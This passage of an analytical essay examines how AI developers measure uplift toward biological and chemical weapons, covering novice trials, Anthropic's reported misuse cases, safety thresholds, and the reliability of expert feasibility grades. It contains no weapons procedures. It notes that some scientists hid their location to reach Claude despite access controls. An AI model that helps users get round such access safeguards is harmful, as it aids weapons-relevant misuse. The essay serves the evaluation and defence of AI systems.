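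These numbers are made up, so they can't establish which group is more dangerous, but they illustrate a practical problem with relying on novice trials. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 people in each arm of the trial. No novice trial could realistically detect a gain that small, even though it might matter more than a large gain among specialists. The numbers also assume that malice is equally common among novices and specialists, which is doubtful, and a group like Aum can recruit people who already have training.

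The Livermore physicists fit neither category, since they were highly trained but new to bomb design. Gupta and colleagues set minimum and maximum levels of training for participants, and the maximum for the nuclear part was two courses in nuclear science. Dobson had taken none and Selden one, so on coursework alone both would have qualified as non-experts, despite their doctorates in physics. Evaluators should measure participants' general ability as well as their coursework, or a few people like Dobson could change the result of a small trial.

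People between novice and specialist may gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill knowledge gaps, while specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If this is right, trials of complete novices and trials of leading specialists could both miss the largest uplift.

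Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 provides a little evidence about whether a biologist from a neighbouring field can do a specialist's work with AI. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

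Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. That may be true, but every team had the model, so the gap may have been small to begin with. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without AI. Having a few teams work without it would have tested that better than asking the participants.

Evaluators should give the same tasks to novices, people with a relevant degree and experts from neighbouring fields, and report the uplift for each group separately.

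### Five cases involving scientists

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. Three involved viruses and two involved toxins. The company withheld names and places, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

The amount of help Claude gave varied widely between cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards had limited the work to its weakest models. Anthropic judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical", meaning help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a user had the newer Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics.

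These cases support one criticism of novice trials. Trained people with access to laboratories use AI for sensitive research, and a trial of beginners would not measure the help they get. Anthropic says it aimed the safeguards on its older models mostly at novices. A company that measures only novice uplift may design its safeguards for the wrong users.

But the cases can't show that trained people are the greater danger. Anthropic picked notable examples from the misuse it detected on its own service, so the absence of novices doesn't indicate how many novices try. It also had no comparison group, and it judged uplift from conversations, which usually don't show what happened in the laboratory.

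Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can determine from these cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. The diseases occur naturally, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. Some of the scientists hid their location to get access to Claude, perhaps because their work was secret, or perhaps only because they wanted the best tools available. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

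For trained people, uplift may mean finishing sooner rather than being more likely to succeed. The times for different stages add up, rather than multiplying as the chances of success at each stage do. Suppose a research project takes one month for the grant application, five for planning and analysis, and 30 in the laboratory. Writing the application instantly would shorten the project by less than 3%. Help with the application would matter much more if the scientists could not get funding without it. Impressive help from a chatbot during a one-hour session is therefore weak evidence of uplift unless we know what was holding up the work.

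### What AI companies measure

Gupta and colleagues reviewed major AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection. They found that this largely depends on whether the model gives non-experts expert-level instruction, and whether that materially improves their ability to produce and use a weapon.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons and well-resourced teams, and a model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, but it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

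Recent tests by three developers cover the five bottlenecks very unevenly:

| | Anthropic (Mythos 5.1) | Amazon's framework | Reflection AI (Beam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Question tests and expert-guided scenarios | Written plans | Question tests and written plans |
| Practical skill | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed, though laboratory trials are starting |
| Judging one's own work | Reviewers noted who caught the model's errors | Not measured | Not measured |
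| Organisation and persistence | Small teams for 16 hours | Individuals for one or two days | Individuals for five hours |
| Access to materials | On paper | On paper | Not measured |
| Group without AI | None described | Yes | None |

The missing comparison groups are the most serious gap. Anthropic ran such comparisons in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, and those with Claude scored much higher than those with only the internet. The company now has less reason to repeat this for CB-1, since it already applies the safeguards a bad result would require, but the public no longer learns how large the uplift is.

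Reflection's baseline creates a different problem. The company asks whether Beam adds to the risk from comparable open-weight models. That is reasonable for a single release decision, but if every developer asks only this, total risk can grow through a series of increases that each look small (the "boiling frog" problem).

A threshold can also rest on an assumption about which bottleneck matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for new weapons, and the company's definition of CB-2 now describes scarce expertise as the primary barrier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this leaves out other ways a model could help. This is a good objection, because a model that made every stage slightly easier, or replaced ten ordinary assistants, could provide a lot of uplift without replacing any world-leading specialist.

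In June 2026, before the update, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Although the threshold did not require it, the company restricted access to the model's more sensitive biological abilities, and did the same for Mythos 5.1.

It is also unclear what result would cross CB-2. According to the Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have. Livermore left its pass mark just as vague. A company could avoid this problem by publishing, before it tests a model,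 the score that would change its decision.

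## How should feasibility grades be validated?

Even if a company publishes its pass mark in advance, it still needs graders who can predict which plans would work. AI companies use feasibility grades when they decide how to release a model, but hardly anyone has checked whether the graders can make these predictions. Since nobody can check this with real weapons plans, researchers could use harmless ones instead, though graders who judge harmless plans well might still misjudge dangerous ones.

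### Writing plans and marking them

In a plan-writing study, participants with and without AI get the same goal and time limit. Experts score their plans against a rubric that lists what to look for and how many points each item is worth. The measured uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores.

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether the writer had used AI. When two graders were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, or 30 percentage points apart on a probability, another expert also graded the plan. The researchers averaged the scores. They counted a difference as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch with AI and for plans revised with AI.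 Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content filter, and found the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Two well-known studies from 2024 found little uplift. In RAND's exercise, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 64% of the time. But 15 teams are too few to detect anything except a huge effect. If about half of them had AI, the exercise would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average AI team's plan beat more than 90% of the plans written without AI.

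OpenAI's study compared GPT-4 plus the internet with the internet alone, using 100 participants, half experts and half students. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild uplift in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the results are poor evidence about current models. Larger samples would have made the comparison of grades more precise but would not have shown whether highly graded plans were more likely to work.

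### What companies disclose about their graders

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed only one controlled trial of this kind, by Anthropic. Deloitte graded plans from groups of 8 to 10 people against a detailed rubric. Gupta and colleagues put the uplift at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. These are ratios of scores, which can differ greatly from ratios of the chance of success. A plan for a bicycle could score 90 out of 100 and still have no chance of working because it leaves out the chain.

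Anthropic partly addressed this problem in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one trial, biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a laboratory protocol, and graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures and the 10 who used an older one averaged 6.6, but nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol.

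This is progress on paper, but a plan with four fatal errors fails as surely as one with six. Anthropic said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. If errors were scattered at random, an average of 1.8 would leave about one plan in six with no fatal error (e⁻¹·⁸ ≈ 0.17), while an average of 4.3 would leave about one in 70. Companies could avoid this guesswork by reporting the share of plans with no fatal error alongside the average. Anthropic warns that even a protocol with a perfect score would be difficult to carry out, so that share would be only an upper limit on success.

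The same system card describes a second trial, in which ten participants wrote longer plans and "multiple external expert graders" evaluated them. The card does not report the number of graders or a measure of how closely they agreed. All ten participants had access to the model, so the graders had to judge its contribution by imagining what the participants would have written without it.

In other tests, experts grade their own work. For the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop scenarios with the model and then rate how feasible the scenarios were and how much the model had helped. These experts know the subject well, but like the Livermore designers, they were judging their own work. They disagreed sharply in chemistry, where two found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague and a third gave it 0 out of 4.

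Experts may also overrate a model outside their own field. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may be worse at noticing errors in unfamiliar subjects. If so, asking more people from outside the field would produce more agreement without making the grade more accurate.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A feasibility grade is a good forecast only if it matches what happens when someone carries out the plan. Graders can agree with one another and with the rubric and still be wrong about the outcome.

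Suppose two experts grade six plans for straightening a buckled bicycle wheel, using a rubric with ten items. Mechanics then follow each plan.

| Plan | Written with AI? | Rubric items met | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Did the plan work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | 9 | 9 | No |
| B | Yes | 8 | 8 | 8 | No |
| C | Yes | 7 | 7 | 7 | No |
| D | No | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| E | No | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
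| F | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |

The graders agree perfectly with each other and with the rubric. But more detailed plans score higher on the rubric, and the three most detailed plans all include instructions to turn the spokes the wrong way, an error that no rubric item covers. The grades alone would show a large uplift, from an average of 3 without AI to 8 with it. But two of the three plans written without AI worked, and none of the AI-assisted plans did.

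Real rubrics can have similar gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring of one of its DNA-design tests may reject approaches that could work and pass some that would not. The company plans to stop using the test.

AI graders don't remove the problem. Reflection AI used a jury of three AI models to grade answers to advanced biology questions by majority vote, using a rubric written by experts. Versions of all three jurors were also among the 13 models tested, so each juror helped grade answers from a version of itself. A majority vote limits the influence of one biased juror, but it can't correct an error that all three make.

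### How closely do graders agree?

Neither Gupta and colleagues nor the two Anthropic system cards give a statistic for agreement between graders. Studies of medical advice and harmless research plans suggest such agreement can be low.

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers about diabetes without knowing whether a chatbot or another clinician had written them. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, so 1 is perfect agreement. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.272 for a single clinician's ratings and 0.529 for the average of three clinicians' ratings.

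A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders when one grader has reliability r:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.272 and k = 3, this is 0.816 ÷ 1.544, or about 0.53, which matches the study's figure. The formula can also show how many graders it would take to reach 0.8, which researchers often treat as good:

| Reliability of one grader | Average of two | Average of three | Graders needed for 0.8 |
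|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 (clinical accuracy in the diabetes study) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 42 |
| 0.272 (overall quality in the diabetes study) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 11 |
| 0.5 (invented, for comparison) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 4 |

The clinicians agreed least about clinical accuracy, which is probably the quality closest to what a feasibility grader has to judge.

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) is closer to a plan-writing study, because experts rated complex AI-generated research plans. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was negative, which can happen when two experts' scores for the same plan are no more alike than their scores for different plans. The study compared two versions of an AI system, and the difference between them was smaller than the average gap between experts' scores for the same output. The paper recommends training graders, showing them worked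 examples and scoring qualities such as factual correctness separately.

More specific rubrics may help. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared doctors with AI systems in simulated consultations. Agreement on the total score from a rubric written for each case was 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was poor on some more subjective qualities, such as whether the doctor or system explained information clearly. A weapons-plan rubric with precise items might therefore produce consistent grades, but it could still leave out the item that matters, as the one for the bicycle wheels did.

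Random disagreement between graders tends to hide uplift. If averaging two graders' scores gives a reliability of 0.43, a study needs about 2.3 times as many participants (1 ÷ 0.43) to detect the same difference in plan quality as it would with perfectly reliable grades. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a small study with inconsistent graders is therefore weak evidence against uplift, because the small sample and the inconsistent grading both make a real effect easier to miss.

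### Two panels, two answers

Amazon's results show how much the choice of expert can matter. Technical experts gave biological plans written with AI an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while security specialists gave the same plans 19.6%. Both panels were estimating the chance for the whole plan, so at least one was badly wrong, and agreement within a panel could not show which.

Amazon compared the lower of the two averages with a threshold of 4%, and the model passed. If it had used the midpoint, about 11%, the model would have exceeded the threshold. A plan has to succeed both scientifically and operationally, so taking the lower number is defensible if each panel is a good judge of the obstacles it knows best. But it also means one overly pessimistic panel is enough to make a model look safe.

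Amazon based the threshold on a database of past plots. None of the 89 biological plots in it caused 100 or more casualties, so Amazon used the four that caused ten or more as an upper bound. Comparing grades with history is a good idea in principle, but the known plots are not a random sample, and a plot in a database is quite different from a plan someone wrote in a day.

The historical figures help reveal an inconsistency in the grades. For chemical plans, the technical experts gave an average of 11% both for the chance of delivering a weapon and for the chance of causing mass casualties. Mass casualties require delivery, so these numbers imply that almost every delivery would cause them. In the database, 214 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, and 11, or about 5% of that number, caused 100 or more casualties. The figures needn't match, because the study's participants were all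 aiming for mass casualties and many real plotters probably were not, but near-certainty is still implausible. The experts may have answered the two questions separately. Researchers can look for such contradictions without anyone carrying out a plan, and could ask graders to resolve them before submitting their scores.

### When expert judgment met a result

The most direct test of expert judgment so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results of the eight-week laboratory trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

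| | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' medians were higher than the actual success rates, and the group that knew the most about laboratory work with viruses overestimated by the most.

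The ranking looks different for uplift. Judging by the ratio of medians, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. These ratios are a rough guide, because a ratio of two medians is not the typical forecaster's own estimate of uplift. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners, with or without AI. The former Soviet weapons scientist who called the work easy until he went through the stages made a similar mistake.

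If other experts also overestimate beginners, the grades in plan-writing studies may be too high. Gupta and colleagues told graders not to penalise a brief plan if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the missing detail. This instruction reduces the advantage of wordy AI text, but it also lets graders credit novices with knowledge they don't have.

The forecasting study also has limits. Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so the actual success rates are uncertain too, with 95% intervals of roughly 2% to 15% without AI and 1% to 13% with it. The overall forecast of 12% without AI could therefore have been right, while the forecast of 27% with AI was clearly too high. None of the differences between groups of forecasters was statistically significant, although the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of random resamples. The forecasters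 also predicted success rates for a group, whereas graders have to judge individual plans.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. They had also estimated the risk that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The second time, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

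Their estimates also became much closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's results and the other forecasts, which everyone had seen, both contributed. People who see one another's answers may converge whether or not the answers are right, so graders should submit their scores before they talk.

The forecasters also predicted the results of future repeats of the trial. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A repeat with current models would show whether the forecasters had learned from their first mistake or had overcorrected.

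### Testing graders on harmless plans

Researchers could test graders directly by having people carry out the graded plans. Suppose that 100 novices write plans for a harmless laboratory task, half of them with AI, and graders give each plan a probability of success. Technicians who haven't seen the grades then follow the plans exactly as written, and someone else records which ones work. The technicians must not correct mistakes. Livermore's staff followed a similar rule when they answered only what the physicists had asked.

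If the novices carried out their own plans, the results would reflect their manual skill as well as the quality of the plans. Testing the plans both ways would show how much skill and plan quality each contribute. In the reanalysis of the eight-week trial, fewer than half of the AI users with a workable cloning plan succeeded. But the reviewers judged those plans after the trial, and in a proper test of graders they would have to judge them beforehand.

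The Brier score is a simple way to score the graders. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the plan works and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose 20 of the 100 plans work. A grader who gives every plan a 20% chance gets a Brier score of 0.16. This grader is well calibrated, because 20% of the plans worked, but can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Another grader gives 80% to 20 plans, of which 16 work, and 5% to the other 80, of which four work. This grader is just as well calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.07. An uplift study needs graders of the second kind, because it depends on graders noticing when one group's plans are better.

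Such a test doesn't have to be enormous to be useful. Suppose two panels disagreed about a set of harmless plans as much as Amazon's panels did about the delivery of a biological weapon, with averages of 7% and 25%. If people carried out 50 of the plans, we would expect three or four successes at the lower rate and 12 or 13 at the higher. Checking very small probabilities would take hundreds of plans.

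### Blinding, confidence and known outcomes

Hiding which group wrote a plan keeps graders from rewarding or punishing the use of AI. In Amazon's study, the staff who checked the plans also removed giveaways, such as a remark that the model had told the writer something. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's style, which researchers can test by asking them to guess which plans involved AI. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has partly failed. An editor could put all the plans into the same plain format, but might fix or introduce errors in the process. Even perfect blinding would not stop graders from favouring fluent plans, whoever wrote them.

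Graders should also record how confident they are before they learn any results. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked people who compared harmless research plans to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they could judge each pair given their familiarity with the topic. They also scored the quality of the rubric items, which could expose a bad rubric early. A rating of 4 out of 5 helps decide whose opinion to weigh more heavily, but only a probability can be checked against the result, and only if somebody eventually carries out the plan.

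Researchers can save time by including plans with known outcomes, such as plans for harmless projects that have already succeeded or failed, or working plans with a fatal error inserted. If graders pass eight of ten sabotaged plans, their approval of the other plans is very weak evidence that those plans would work. If they catch all ten, they can detect those particular errors, which may be more obvious than the ones people make naturally. Graders might also recognise a published project and remember how it ended. Failed projects are harder to find because people seldom write them up.

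Old weapons plans would be a bad source of known outcomes, even for graders with security clearances. There are few of them, the people behind them often failed for several reasons at once, and circulating them would be dangerous.

### Would accuracy carry over?

Graders who do well on harmless plans have shown only that they can judge harmless plans. Gupta and colleagues call their experts' assessments "necessarily projective" because nobody carried out the plans, and a good record on other plans would not change that. Livermore's reviewers could compare a new bomb design with similar devices that had exploded, but a grader with an excellent record on bacterial cultures has no comparable experience of attacks.

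Weapons plans also involve obstacles that harmless tasks leave out, such as controls on materials and the risk of arrest. Graders may judge a weapons plan differently from a bicycle repair because they know that a low grade for the plan could help a company release its model and a high grade could delay it.

Researchers can at least measure how much graders' accuracy falls as harmless tasks become less familiar. They could test graders on a familiar laboratory technique, then on the same technique with a different harmless organism, and then on a project in another field that includes finding premises and ordinary supplies. There would be little reason to trust the graders on weapons if their accuracy fell sharply across these tasks. Trusting them would be more reasonable if it didn't, but the step from the last harmless task to a real weapon would remain untested.

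The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, rising to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised beginners' laboratory success rate from 5% to 25%. So they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. One year without an outbreak could hardly show whether they were right, because even if the true risk were 3%, ten times their original estimate, there would be a 97% chance of no outbreak that year.
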